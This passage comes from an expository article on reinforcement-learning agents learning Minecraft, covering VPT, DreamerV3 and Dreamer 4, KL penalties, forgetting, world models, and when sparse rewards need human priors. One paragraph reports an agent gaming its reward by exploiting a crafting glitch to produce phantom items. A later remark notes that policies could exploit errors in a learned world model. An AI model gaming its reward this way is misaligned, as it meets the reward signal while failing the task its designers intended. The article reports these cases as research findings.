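| Random parameters | No | Almost 0 | Some sticks, but never reliable log collection |
| Foundation model | Yes | About 13 | Iron ore and furnaces |
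| Early-game model | Yes | 25 | The whole list |
| Early-game model | No | At most about 4 | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

The randomly initialised agent got its few sticks by breaking leaves, which sometimes drop them. An entropy bonus didn't help it learn to chop wood, and neither did the milestone list, because rewards for intermediate steps only help an agent that can reach the first one.

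The foundation model learned to mine iron ore but never learned to smelt it into ingots. Baker and colleagues think this was because it was too unlikely to smelt anything by chance, even when it had ore and a furnace. Starting from the early-game model solved this. Although the house-building model could already make stone tools and learned faster at first in preliminary runs, the early-game model overtook it after 800,000 episodes and was more likely to smelt iron.

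The agent that started from the early-game model collected diamonds more often than people with the same goal, but made fewer diamond pickaxes:

| Item obtained within ten minutes | Agent | Human players |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | Over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | Almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

Four in five of the people who found a diamond went on to make the pickaxe, compared with about one in eight of the agent's successful searches. *Interpretability in Action* (2024), a study of the released agent, gives similar rates of about 80%, 20% and 2%. The agent was therefore at human level for diamonds but well short of it for the pickaxe, its nominal goal. (Whether it was seeking diamonds or just working through the list is a separate question.)

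A later account, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), written with Jeff Clune of the VPT team, suggests another reason why the foundation model got stuck. It describes a glitch in the game's recipe book that let the agent make an item appear without using any materials, by clicking on it and closing the inventory at the right moment. The item was useless, but the reward function counted it. According to this account, the agent learned to "craft" such phantom items and so failed to learn even the steps needed for a pickaxe.

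This is hard to reconcile with the original results, in which an agent trained from the same starting policy mined iron ore, which requires a real stone pickaxe. The two accounts may describe different runs. A phantom furnace could also explain the failure to smelt iron, although neither account reports one. Dharna and colleagues say the agent trained from the early-game model did not fall into this trap.

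### Losing a skill before it pays

Without the KL penalty, progress stalled after about 100,000 episodes, and the agent collected only the four items that the early-game model could already get before reinforcement learning. Baker and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on one task makes it lose its ability to do another.

The videos include people smelting iron, so the cloned policy probably had some tendency to do it. Each update for chopping wood changed parameters that smelting also depended on, and rewards for smelting couldn't correct those changes because the agent at first never got far enough to use a furnace.

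Suppose, for illustration, that the cloned policy would smelt iron in 5% of its visits to a furnace. It would succeed about 50 times in a thousand visits, and the rewards would make smelting more common. If training on wood has already cut that chance to one in a million, a thousand visits will almost certainly produce no ingots, and the agent will have no smelting reward to learn from. Training can therefore erase a skill in the prior that is rewarded only much later, before the agent has any chance to use it. The problem with AlphaStar's air units was different, because the agent could try the strategy and lose.

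The KL penalty slows this drift and can also help the agent recover. The frozen copy still tends to smelt iron, so once the agent reaches a furnace, the penalty pulls it back toward that behaviour.

The VPT experiment doesn't prove that forgetting was the cause. Baker and colleagues ran each condition once and didn't directly measure whether the smelting skill had disappeared. The run without the penalty also used a learning rate about seven times lower, because at the usual rate the agent didn't even learn to collect logs. The lower rate was the best of five they tried. They suspect that the penalty also stabilised training by preventing large early changes to the policy.

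Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*. They gave a simulated robot arm four tasks to complete in order, starting from a policy that had mastered only the last two. While learning the first two, the policy rapidly lost the ability to do the last two, and it ended up no better than one trained from scratch. When they added a penalty for departing from the old policy in stored situations from its earlier training, the arm completed all four tasks 80% of the time.

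A penalty like VPT's, which applies in the situations the agent currently reaches, failed on the robot tasks. The old policy had never learned the first two tasks, so the penalty pulled the agent toward useless actions in them. The same kind of penalty worked best in NetHack, a dungeon game, where the old policy had imitated a capable bot from the first level on. Fine-tuning with the penalty raised the score from about 5,000 to more than 10,000, while fine-tuning without it made the policy worse. VPT is closer to the NetHack case because its videos cover the start of the game as well as the later stages.

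Language models can lose skills in a similar way. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) collected correct solutions that models had produced during reinforcement learning, then trained fresh copies of the models on these solutions, either in their original order or shuffled. The original order caused more forgetting in all six comparisons. Mixing in earlier successes during training reduced the forgetting.

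According to *GROOT* (2023), the VPT agent trained for diamonds lost most of its other abilities despite the penalty, and it was worse at exploring than the early-game model it came from.

### The agents that followed

Researchers have since applied VPT's labelling method beyond Minecraft. *D2E* (2025) trained one inverse dynamics model on many kinds of desktop activity so that it could label videos of games it had never seen. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) inferred clicks and typing from screen recordings of ordinary software. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* applied the method at the largest scale, using 40,000 hours of contractor recordings to label 11 million hours of screen video. A policy trained on the inferred labels learned mouse control better than one trained on the contractors' recordings, but it learned typing more slowly. The company attributes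 the slower typing to labelling errors.

The original VPT agent could not follow instructions. Baker and colleagues tried giving the foundation model captions of what players were saying in the videos. The model travelled farther when the text said it was going to find water, but they could not get it to hunt or to craft a chosen item. STEVE-1 (2023) built on VPT to follow short written commands.

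More recent agents start from models that already understand language and images. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent built on Google's Gemini that learned first from recorded human play in several games and then through reinforcement learning. It roughly doubled its predecessor's success rate in the games it trained on. The developers kept Minecraft out of training so they could test the agent on it.

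*HiSTEVE 1.0* (Tang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) splits the work between two models. A language model chooses the next subtask, and a second model carries it out with keyboard and mouse. The second model was trained on Minecraft knowledge, then by imitation, then by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty for moving away from a fixed policy. Reinforcement learning raised its success on short tasks from 65% to 81% but left its success on long ones at 14%. In a separate test, the planning system, which has a memory and checks whether each subtask is finished, raised success on long tasks from 11% to 25%. The agent can make an iron pickaxe from scratch. VPT's agent got further after training for a single goal, but the HiSTEVE agent can also pursue other goals.

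Two recent approaches rely less on human keypresses. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) introduces Dreamer 4, which beat two versions of VPT at every milestone in a test that allowed no practice in the game itself. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) uses programs to generate games and play them, then trains agents on the resulting demonstrations instead of new human recordings.

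Other Minecraft agents don't use the keyboard and mouse. *See and Think* (2023) describes Voyager, in which GPT-4 makes plans and writes code to carry them out, and *Ghost in the Minecraft* (2023) reports a language-model agent that obtained diamonds using structured actions. *RL-GPT* (2024) combined generated code with reinforcement learning and found diamonds in just over 8% of attempts. It also cites a 60% success rate for a version of another agent, DEPS, that ran code written by people. Finding a diamond therefore takes far less learning with suitable commands than with the human controls.

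In October 2026, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu reported in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* that four language-model agents had defeated the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss, on Easy difficulty. The agents started in a random world with no assigned roles and wrote 2,783 programs using Mineflayer, a standard library for Minecraft bots. They had stone tools after six minutes and iron tools after fourteen, but killing the dragon took more than 27 hours and 605 deaths. Mineflayer lets a program dig out a block with a single command, so the agents never had to learn to hold down the attack button for sixty steps.

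## Learning inside a world model: DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4

In the VPT experiments, the agent that started from random parameters never learned to collect logs reliably. DreamerV3 also started from random parameters but found diamonds. It had easier controls, but unlike the VPT agent, it also built a model of the game and practised inside it.

A world model is a network that predicts what an agent will observe and what reward it will receive after a given action. AlphaZero could simulate its games perfectly because it was given the rules, but a Dreamer agent has to learn its simulator from recorded play. The agent then trains its policy on play predicted by the model, which researchers call training in imagination.

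*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) presents DreamerV3 as the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data or a curriculum. Its successor, Dreamer 4, instead learned from recordings of people playing and never practised in the real game.

### Predicting one step

Suppose the agent is facing a tree and presses attack. An encoder network compresses the next screen image, together with numbers such as inventory counts, into a compact code, z. Another network updates a running memory, h, at every step from the previous memory, the previous code and the action. The world model uses h and z to predict the reward, predict whether the episode continues and reconstruct the image.

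The model also predicts z from h alone, before it receives the new image. During training, it compares this prediction with the code that the encoder produces from the real image. In imagination there is no real image, so the model uses its prediction in place of the code and continues from there. A model that has learned how trees break can therefore predict a log, and the reward for it, without running the game.

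Training minimises the sum of three losses:

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 × L_rep

L_pred is the error in predicting the image, the reward and the end of the episode. L_dyn is the KL divergence between the encoder's code and the guess, and it adjusts only the guess. L_rep is the same divergence but adjusts only the encoder, making its codes easier to predict. L_rep has a low weight because an encoder could make its codes perfectly predictable by ignoring the image. Training also guards against this by ignoring both divergences once they fall below a small threshold.

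DreamerV3 trains its world model and policy at the same time, while the agent keeps playing. It stores the agent's experience and, in Minecraft, trains on each recorded step about 32 times.

### How sixteen steps reach further

Hafner and colleagues call the policy the actor and the value function the critic. Both learn from imagined 16-step trajectories that start from situations in recorded play. In Minecraft, 16 steps last 0.8 seconds, which is too short to accomplish much.

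Longer trajectories would give prediction errors more time to build up. In *Embodied Graph*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had DreamerV3's world model predict up to 500 steps without new images, and its error relative to the first step kept growing.

The critic makes up for the short trajectories by estimating the rewards that lie beyond the last step. Leaving out a refinement that blends in the critic's estimates along the way, the return from the start of the trajectory is

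R₁ = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ¹⁴r₁₅ + γ¹⁵v₁₆

where v₁₆ is the critic's value for the last imagined situation and γ is 0.997.

For example, suppose an imagined trajectory contains no reward but ends beside a tree, in a situation that the critic values at 0.9. The return is 0.997¹⁵ × 0.9, or 0.86. If the critic had valued the starting situation at 0.5, the return is 0.36 higher than expected, and the update makes the trajectory's actions more likely. Training also raises the critic's value for the starting situation toward 0.86. Other trajectories that end in this starting situation then have higher returns, so the value of the log spreads backwards about 15 steps at a time. AlphaZero's values spread back from checkmate in much the same way.

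The discount factor limits how far ahead DreamerV3 can learn from rewards. A reward 17 seconds away counts for 37% of its value, and one a minute away for less than 3%. VPT discounted rewards more slowly, so one 50 seconds away still counted for 37%. DreamerV3 therefore depends even more than VPT on having another reward nearby, and a diamond several minutes away has almost no direct influence on what it learns.

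DreamerV3 trains the actor with the policy gradient, adding a small entropy bonus to encourage exploration and rescaling the returns so that the same bonus works in games with large and small rewards. It divides the returns by the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns, but never by less than 1. Without that floor, an agent that had found no rewards could have returns that differed only by noise of about 0.001, and the division would amplify this noise enough to outweigh the entropy bonus.

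When DreamerV3 plays the real game, its actor chooses each action directly from the world model's codes and memory, without searching ahead as AlphaZero does.

### What the images teach

A Minecraft episode lasts up to 36,000 steps and contains at most 12 rewards, apart from tiny ones for health. Each step also provides an image made of 12,288 numbers. A network that reconstructs these images learns something at every step, whereas rewards alone would give it very little to learn from.

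To predict the next image, the model needs to represent things like trees, stone and the effect of an attack on each. When the agent first receives a reward for collecting a log, the network already has features that describe the situation, so it only has to connect the reward to them.

Hafner and colleagues tested which training signals DreamerV3 needs to shape its codes and memory, using two ablations on 14 tasks. In one, they stopped the image reconstruction from shaping the codes and memory, so only the reward and value predictions did. In the other, they kept the reconstruction and stopped the reward and value predictions from shaping them. DreamerV3 depended mostly on the reconstruction, and the reward and value signals improved performance further on only some of the tasks. Most earlier reinforcement learning algorithms rely on rewards and values to shape their internal representations.

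Predicting images doesn't solve the problem of finding the first reward, however. If the agent has never collected a log, its reward predictor has been trained only on zeros, so nothing in its training data would lead it to predict a reward for collecting one. Every imagined trajectory then has the same return, and the actor learns no more from these trajectories than it would from the real game.

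*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the same work, includes a direct test of exploration. On BSuite, a collection of small diagnostic tasks, DreamerV3 had the best average score of the algorithms compared. In the exploration category, however, it scored 0.01 out of 1, while Boot DQN, an algorithm built for exploration, scored 0.68. A world model thus helps an agent make the most of a reward it has found, but DreamerV3 has no special method for finding one.

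### A diamond in every run, but in few episodes

In Minecraft, DreamerV3 earned +1 the first time in each episode that it obtained each of twelve items: a log, planks, a stick, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, iron ore, a furnace, an iron ingot, an iron pickaxe and a diamond. The first reward, for the log, was within reach. The agent also lost 0.01 for every heart it lost and gained 0.01 for every heart it regained. Unlike VPT's milestone list, this one rewarded only one of each item, so the agent had to learn for itself that an iron pickaxe takes three ingots.

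Hafner and colleagues trained ten agents for 100 million steps each, and all ten found at least one diamond. Under the same conditions, no agent trained with PPO, IMPALA or Rainbow found any, although some got as far as the iron pickaxe. The preprint gives the average returns, out of a maximum of about 12:

| Algorithm | Average return | Agents that ever found a diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 9.1 | 100% |
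| IMPALA | 7.1 | 0% |
| Rainbow | 6.3 | 0% |
| PPO | 5.1 | 0% |

All the algorithms played the same amount but used different amounts of computation. The PPO implementation runs about ten times faster than DreamerV3 when the game runs fast enough, so with equal computation PPO could have played much more.

All ten DreamerV3 agents found at least one diamond, but at the end of training, according to the preprint, they found one in only 0.4% of episodes, or one in 250. At that rate, an agent has a 98% chance of finding at least one diamond in 1,000 episodes, and a run of 100 million steps contains at least 2,778. All ten agents could therefore succeed even though nearly all of their episodes failed.

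Each run took about nine days on one graphics processor, while VPT's foundation model took nine days on 720. The agent played 64 copies of the game in parallel and accumulated about 1,400 hours, or 58 days, of play. Scientific American (2025) reported that Dreamer needs "around nine days of continuous play" to find a diamond, but that figure matches the elapsed time of the whole training run, not the amount of play.

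### Faster blocks and 25 actions

Hafner and colleagues gave DreamerV3 25 actions, including ready-made commands for crafting and equipping items, instead of the human controls that VPT used. It also received exact counts of the items in its inventory and the highest count of each item so far in the episode, so it could tell which milestones it had reached. They also fixed small nuisances, such as by making the jump command move the agent forward as well, since jumping on the spot doesn't get it onto a block.

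More importantly, they made blocks break within a few steps. They calculate that at normal speed, an agent choosing at random among 25 actions would have a chance of about 10⁻⁵⁶⁰ of breaking a wood block in front of it, and conclude that an agent can't discover this behaviour from scratch without priors about how people use computers. Their calculation assumes 400 attacks in a row. With VPT's figure of sixty attacks, the chance would be about 10⁻⁸⁴, which is still negligible in practice. If four attacks are enough, the chance is 1 in 390,625, and an agent that spends much time near trees will soon get a log.

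Hafner and colleagues argue that holding down a button for hundreds of steps isn't what makes Minecraft an interesting challenge. That is reasonable, and the easier version was still hard, since three other algorithms failed to find a diamond. But the agent learned "from scratch" only in the sense that it used no human recordings. It still had human help, because the designers changed the controls and chose the milestones.

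### Dreamer 4: three stages without the game

Dreamer 4 returned to keyboard and mouse controls, with no shortcut for crafting items. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* set it the task of finding diamonds without any practice in the real game. This restriction was motivated partly by robotics, where trying out a half-trained policy can be slow or dangerous.

The only data was 2,541 hours of the contractor recordings that OpenAI had made for VPT. Training had three stages:

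1. The world model learned to predict the video from the preceding frames and actions.
2. The researchers added a policy and a reward predictor to the same network. The policy learned by behavioural cloning on 20 tasks, such as mining a log or crafting a furnace, with the current task as an input. The reward predictor learned to recognise when the player had completed each task, using events logged in the recordings.
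3. The policy improved by reinforcement learning on imagined play. The world model and the reward predictor stayed fixed, so no reward ever came from the game.

The imagined play starts from moments in the recordings, and half of the sequences show a player completing one of the tasks. The VPT agent had to gather wood, stone and iron ore before it could practise smelting, and by then it might have lost the skill. Dreamer 4 avoids this problem because it can start next to a furnace that a human player built.

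Like VPT and AlphaStar, Dreamer 4 pays a KL penalty for departing from a frozen copy of the cloned policy. Its loss in the third stage is

½ × (average of log π over worse-than-expected steps) − ½ × (average of log π over better-than-expected steps) + 0.3 × (average KL penalty)

where log π is the log-probability of the action the agent took. This works like the policy gradient, except that the size of the gap between the return and the value function's prediction doesn't matter, so a task with large returns can't crowd out the others.

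Dreamer 4's penalty uses the opposite direction of the KL divergence from AlphaStar's, so it penalizes the agent little for dropping human habits but heavily for doing things people rarely do. In the earlier example, the cloned policy built air units 10% of the time. If the agent cuts that to 0.01%, AlphaStar's penalty is 0.60 and keeps rising as the probability falls, while in Dreamer 4's direction it is 0.10 and can barely rise further. If the agent instead spends half its time on an action that the cloned policy takes once in 10,000 steps, the penalty is 3.9 in Dreamer 4's direction and 0.69 in AlphaStar's.

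That choice makes sense for an agent that trains inside a learned model, because the model's predictions are likely to be least reliable for behaviour that the recordings don't contain. A policy could learn to exploit a prediction error, such as an ingot that appears from nowhere, and then fail in the real game.

### How good the simulator is

To check the world model itself, a person tried to carry out 16 tasks inside it with a mouse and keyboard, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The player completed 14. In Oasis, an earlier Minecraft world model, the number was 5, partly because Oasis tended to fill in large structures after the player had placed a few blocks.

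Dreamer 4's model has a memory of only 9.6 seconds. It also sometimes shows inventory items unclearly or changes them over time, which is a problem because the task depends on counting planks and ingots.

The model needed few recorded actions. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained it on all the video but supplied the key presses and mouse movements for only 100 hours. It achieved 85% of the benefit of having all the actions on one measure of image accuracy, and all of the benefit on another. When they supplied actions only for the Overworld, where the game begins, the model still achieved about three quarters or more of the benefit in the Nether and the End, two other dimensions that look very different. A world model could therefore learn mostly from ordinary web video, although the agent that found diamonds trained with all the recorded actions.

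### Cloning with and without imagination

The researchers tested each agent in 1,000 episodes of an hour each, in random worlds and with an empty inventory at the start. All the agents in this table except VPT learned from the contractor recordings and received the current task as an input:

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron ingot | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT's early-game model, before reinforcement learning | 0% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
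| Cloning from random parameters | 53.8% | 4.3% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Cloning from Gemma 3 | 76.7% | 22.5% | 11.2% | 0% |
| Cloning from the world model | 89.4% | 27.8% | 16.9% | 0% |
| Dreamer 4, with imagination training | 90.1% | 39.5% | 29.0% | 0.7% |

Google had trained Gemma 3 on text and images, using more data and computation than went into the world model. Even so, a policy cloned from the world model made iron pickaxes more often than one cloned from Gemma 3. Learning to predict Minecraft video was better preparation for playing Minecraft than broad knowledge of images and language, which is consistent with the ablation of DreamerV3's reconstruction signal.

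Imagination training barely changed how often the agent reached early milestones, which the cloned policy already reached in most episodes. It raised the success rate for iron pickaxes from 16.9% to 29.0% and cut the average time to get one in successful episodes from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes.

Diamonds were found in only seven episodes, all by the policy trained in imagination. If the policies with and without imagination training were equally good, the imagination-trained one would find all seven less than 1% of the time, so the difference is probably real. That agent made an iron pickaxe, the tool it needed to mine diamonds, in 290 episodes, but found a diamond in only about one in forty of those.

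VPT's final agent did much better, but it had practised in the real game:

| | VPT after reinforcement learning | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human play used to train the policy | About 70,000 hours of web video | None | 2,541 hours |
| Practice in the game | 194,000 hours | 1,400 hours | None |
| Controls | Keyboard and mouse | 25 actions, simple crafting, fast block breaking | Keyboard and mouse |
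| Episode length | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Episodes with a diamond | Almost 20% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

According to its paper, Dreamer 4 used 100 times less data than VPT's cloned policy. That figure counts all 270,000 hours of video OpenAI collected. Compared with the 70,000 hours left after filtering, Dreamer 4 used about 28 times less.

### Twenty-five prompts to a diamond

During the test, a fixed list of 25 prompts sets Dreamer 4's tasks, so the agent doesn't decide for itself to make a furnace or look for iron. The list begins with mining ten logs and crafting twenty planks, and goes on through the wooden, stone and iron pickaxes. The final prompt, to mine diamonds, has no limit and stays in force until the episode ends.

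The list also addresses a problem from the VPT experiments, where an agent that dug straight down left its crafting table on the surface. Dreamer 4 is prompted to craft and place a new table before each pickaxe or furnace that needs one, for a total of three tables.

Without these task prompts, the policy cloned from the world model made a stone pickaxe in 38.4% of episodes instead of 89.4%, and an iron pickaxe in 0.1% instead of 16.9%. Removing the prompts had a bigger effect than imagination training did. The researchers didn't report imagination training without task prompts, so it isn't clear how far Dreamer 4 would get if it had to work out the order of the tasks on its own.

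Language models can now supply such intermediate goals. In *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents*, Tang, Allen and colleagues (2026) combined a controller like DreamerV3 with a vision-language model that sends it written instructions. To teach the controller to follow them, they had GPT-4o describe short stretches of the controller's own play, then trained the controller to reproduce those actions when given the description. This required no human demonstrations. Across seven environments, including the Minecraft diamond task, the controller did better with instructions than without, and better than a vision-language model that chose every action itself.

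*ARM-FM* (2025) instead used a pretrained model to write the rewards. In Craftium, a Minecraft-like world, a PPO agent rewarded only for obtaining a diamond made negligible progress. With generated rewards for the intermediate steps, PPO consistently learned the whole sequence of wood, stone, iron and diamond.

### Objects instead of pixels

Wu and colleagues tried to improve the world model itself. Their Relational World Model predicts changes in a graph of objects rather than in an image. Getting a needed item may alter only a few pixels, while turning the camera alters nearly all of them, so a model that learns from pixels can end up learning mostly to predict changes that don't matter. Every 50 steps, the agent uses the graph to choose an object to approach or act on, and a DreamerV3 agent carries out the movements.

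After 5 million steps, DreamerV3 with a graph of objects found diamonds in 6.9% of episodes, while DreamerV3 alone found none. The rate fell to zero when the researchers included every object the agent saw in the graph, rather than only selected ones, and to 2.5% when they removed the connections between objects.

The 6.9% isn't comparable with DreamerV3's original 0.4%, because these agents start with the tools they need and only have to find and mine the diamond. Blocks also break faster than normal. In this experiment, DreamerV3 had only a twentieth of its original training, and the new agent relies on a separate network, trained on labelled images, to recognise objects. The experiment provides evidence that the graph helps with searching, but it doesn't test the long crafting sequence normally needed beforehand.

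The strongest recent Minecraft result came from four Gemini agents that killed the Ender Dragon without a learned world model of this kind. Eighteen months earlier, in an April 2025 news article that Scientific American reprinted, Jeff Clune of the VPT team had called killing the dragon an even bigger target than diamonds. The agents had diamonds within two hours. Faldor and colleagues gave them no training specific to Minecraft, and estimate that the run cost about $520 at list prices up to the dragon's defeat. The agents read the game's state as text, so unlike Dreamer 4 they didn't have to interpret raw images.

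## Which sparse objectives need a prior

A simple argument separates chess from Minecraft:

1. An agent can learn from outcomes only if its outcomes vary.
2. In a long single-player task, random play almost never succeeds, so the outcomes don't vary.
3. When an agent plays a symmetric game against an equal copy of itself, the outcomes vary at every level of skill.
4. So sparse single-player objectives need a prior, and competitive ones do not.

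Berner and colleagues come close to the second half of this conclusion when they hypothesise that their methods can solve any game between two teams with opposed interests, as long as developers can run hundreds of thousands of copies in parallel. But *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* calls human data critical to AlphaStar's results, and StarCraft also pits opposing sides against each other. DreamerV3 appears to be an exception to the first half, since it found diamonds without any human recordings.

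### How often an agent has to succeed

The first premise follows from the update rule, and an experiment with language models supports it. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), researchers rewarded models only for producing a particular quotation. Models that had already learned the quotation from examples soon earned the reward reliably. An unmodified Qwen3-8B never produced the quotation during training, so it received no reward and did not learn.

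But a single success is rarely enough. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how many it takes. They trained small language models from scratch on nine million text puzzles, such as opening a chest with a key. The key fails a fifth of the time by bad luck. In 5% of cases the lock has changed, and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. After two failures with the key, the hammer is more likely to work. The researchers controlled how often the puzzles showed this switch from the key to another tool, then trained the models further, rewarding them only for getting out of the room.

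Their algorithm has the model attempt each puzzle several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, the model learns nothing from that group. When a single attempt has a chance q of switching and winning, a group of N attempts contains at least one such win with probability

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

Adding these probabilities over all the groups in a run gives the expected number of successful groups. One run in ten learned to switch when this number was about 10, half did when it was about 35, and nine in ten did when it was about 80.

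This count explains why group size matters. Suppose q is 2% on changed locks, and a run makes 102,400 attempts. In groups of 4, about 1,280 groups face a changed lock, and each has a 7.8% chance of containing a win, so the run can expect about 99 successful groups. In groups of 256, about 20 groups face a changed lock, and nearly all of them contain a win, so about 20 succeed. In the experiment, 9 of 10 runs learned to switch with groups of 4, and 1 of 10 did with groups of 256.

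When the switch appeared in at most one in 232 puzzle decisions, none of 90 runs learned it, and training made it rarer still. With four or eight times as much training at the 1-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs learned it without a better prior. More attempts would also be enough for the Minecraft tree, but they would take a few billion years, so "needs a prior" can only mean "needs one to succeed within a realistic amount of training".

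An agent also does not have to succeed at every part of a task. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the nine obstacles but learned to use it there anyway, apparently because it had learned a general habit of switching tools from its experience with the other eight. The models had at most 85 million parameters, and the threshold of 35 is specific to this puzzle world. A larger network might generalise from fewer successes.

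### The cost of searching blindly

The second premise is right when the objective requires an exact sequence. For example, a lock with ten dials of ten digits each opens only when every digit is correct. A wrong attempt rules out only that combination, so no learning algorithm can open the lock in fewer than about five billion attempts on average. But if each dial clicks at the right digit, a hundred attempts are always enough.

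Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove similar results for a simplified language model in which only the last layer learns. A response consists of N tokens (words or pieces of words), with k options for each. If the model starts out no better than chance and is rewarded only for a completely correct response, it may need a number of attempts that grows like kᴺ. If it already answers correctly with probability α, the number of attempts needed to make that answer reliable grows only like 1/α. If the model is rewarded after each token, the number of attempts grows in proportion to N instead of exponentially.

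Most real tasks have more structure than a combination lock, and an algorithm can use that structure to explore. How much does this help? Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, separate the number of rewards an algorithm must collect from the computation it must do. They measure how well a starting model covers good responses by the largest value of

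π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

where π\* is the best policy, π_ref is the starting model, and y is a response to the prompt x. If the best policy produces a certain proof half the time and the starting model produces it once in a million attempts, the ratio is 500,000.

An algorithm that chooses informative responses can learn from few rewards even when this ratio is huge, because the rewards for some responses help it predict the rewards for similar ones. But it has to find the informative responses by sampling from the model, and Foster and his co-authors prove that the number of samples it needs grows at least in proportion to the ratio, up to a ceiling that depends on the strength of the KL penalty. Choosing responses this way can therefore greatly reduce the feedback needed, but the starting model must still sometimes get the answer right.

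These proofs assume that the algorithm can reach responses only by sampling from the model. A game designer can also change the controls. Random play almost never cuts down a tree when that takes sixty attacks, but it often does when it takes four, so whether the second premise holds depends on the controls as well as the task.

### What a contest leaves undiscovered

Two equal copies playing each other keep winning and losing, except in games that drift into endless draws. But their results can favour a strategy only if one copy tries it and plays it well enough to gain from it. Without human data, AlphaStar stayed weaker than StarCraft's Very Easy bot. Its games still had winners, but those wins could reflect small differences between poor strategies, while a good strategy needed thousands of well-chosen actions before it gave an advantage.

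Training can even make a good strategy rarer while results improve. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a policy that starts with a probability of 1/6 on the best response and 1/3 on a worse one, with the rest spread over responses that earn nothing. Suppose the best response earns 1 and the worse one 0.9, for an average reward of 0.47. The policy gradient changes the raw score behind each response's probability, on average, in proportion to

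probability × (reward − average reward)

That comes to 0.089 for the best response and 0.144 for the worse one, which pulls ahead only because the policy tries it more often. The paper proves that in its example, REINFORCE with a fixed learning rate must pass through a stage where the best response is exponentially rare, even though the average reward keeps rising as that response becomes rarer. In StarCraft, ground units could crowd out air units in the same way while the agent's win rate went up.

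An agent can learn to win without human data even when the number of possible actions is very large. In the board game Diplomacy, players write orders for all their armies and fleets in secret and reveal them at the same time. A player often has more than 10²⁰ combinations to choose from. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA on a two-player version, France against Austria, starting from random parameters and using no human games or shaped rewards. It scored 87% in 26 games against top players of that version, or 78% after a correction for luck.

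DORA did get other help from having the exact rules, which let it work out the position that any set of orders would produce and search one turn ahead. It also had a rule of thumb for finding new orders, which was to start from the best combinations it had found and change the orders of units close to one randomly chosen place. Good orders can be very hard to find at random. In one position that Bakhtin and his co-authors show, exactly two combinations would drive out a key French unit, and a random combination has about a one in a million chance of being one of them. In tests with a smaller network, the rule of thumb raised DORA's rating from 927 to 1,023 Elo, while adding random legal combinations raised it only to 956.

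AlphaStar had no simulator to search with, and DeepMind avoided search because models of StarCraft are imperfect. StarCraft agents may lack a way to test ideas with little computation, and human replays and TStarBot1's ready-made commands may both be substitutes for it.

An objective therefore needs a prior when the current policy finds the next improvement too rarely for training to reinforce it, regardless of the number of players. Contests tend to offer small improvements at every level of play, while tasks with a single distant reward seldom do.

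### Knowledge of behaviour, reward and the world

DreamerV3 used no human recordings, but it still had a human prior. Hafner and colleagues rewarded it for collecting each of twelve items, a route to the diamond laid out by people who knew the game. Suppose an agent that can reliably get each item has a 1% chance per episode of stumbling on the next. If only the diamond is rewarded and the agent learns nothing along the way, its chance of completing all twelve steps in an episode is 10⁻²⁴. With a reward at every step, it needs about 100 episodes for each first success, or about 1,200 in total, plus the episodes it takes to make each step reliable.

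Hafner et al. report no run without the list of intermediate rewards. The closest test is the PPO agent in Craftium, which needed such rewards to make any progress.

The agents had three kinds of prior. AlphaStar and VPT had a prior over behaviour, because imitation made useful actions more likely before any reward arrived. DreamerV3's simplified controls were also a prior over behaviour, because they changed what random play was likely to do. OpenAI Five's reward table and the Minecraft milestone lists were priors over reward, which let the agent reach its next reward sooner. AlphaZero and DORA had a prior over how the world works, because they were given its exact rules.

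A learned world model counts as a prior only if it comes from earlier data. Dreamer 4's model qualifies because it learned from recordings before the policy began to practise. DreamerV3 started with random parameters and learned its model from its own play, so it had no such prior.

### The agents side by side

| Agent | Episode length | Choices per step | Rewarded events | Human play | Other knowledge supplied | Without the aid |
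|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (chess) | About 80 moves | About 35 | Result of the game | None | Exact rules, used for search | No such run |
| OpenAI Five | About 20,000 steps | 8,000 to 80,000 | Winning and 20 other events | Item statistics only | Reward weights, scripts, randomised games | Wins alone: beat the scripted bot but learned more slowly |
| AlphaStar | Thousands of actions | About 10²⁶ | Result of the game, similarity to human strategies | 971,000 replays | League of opponents | No human data: below the Very Easy bot |
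| VPT | 12,000 actions | Keys and mouse movements | 15 kinds of item | About 70,000 hours of video | Milestone list | Random start: almost no reward |
| DreamerV3 | Up to 36,000 steps | 25 | 12 kinds of item, changes in health | None | Milestone list, crafting commands, fast block breaking | No such run |
| Dreamer 4 | Up to 60 minutes | Keys and mouse movements | 20 tasks | 2,541 hours of recordings | List of 25 prompts | Cloned policy without prompts: iron pickaxe in 0.1% of episodes instead of 16.9% |

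It's easy to read too much into this table. The rows differ in nearly everything at once, so they can't show which difference mattered.

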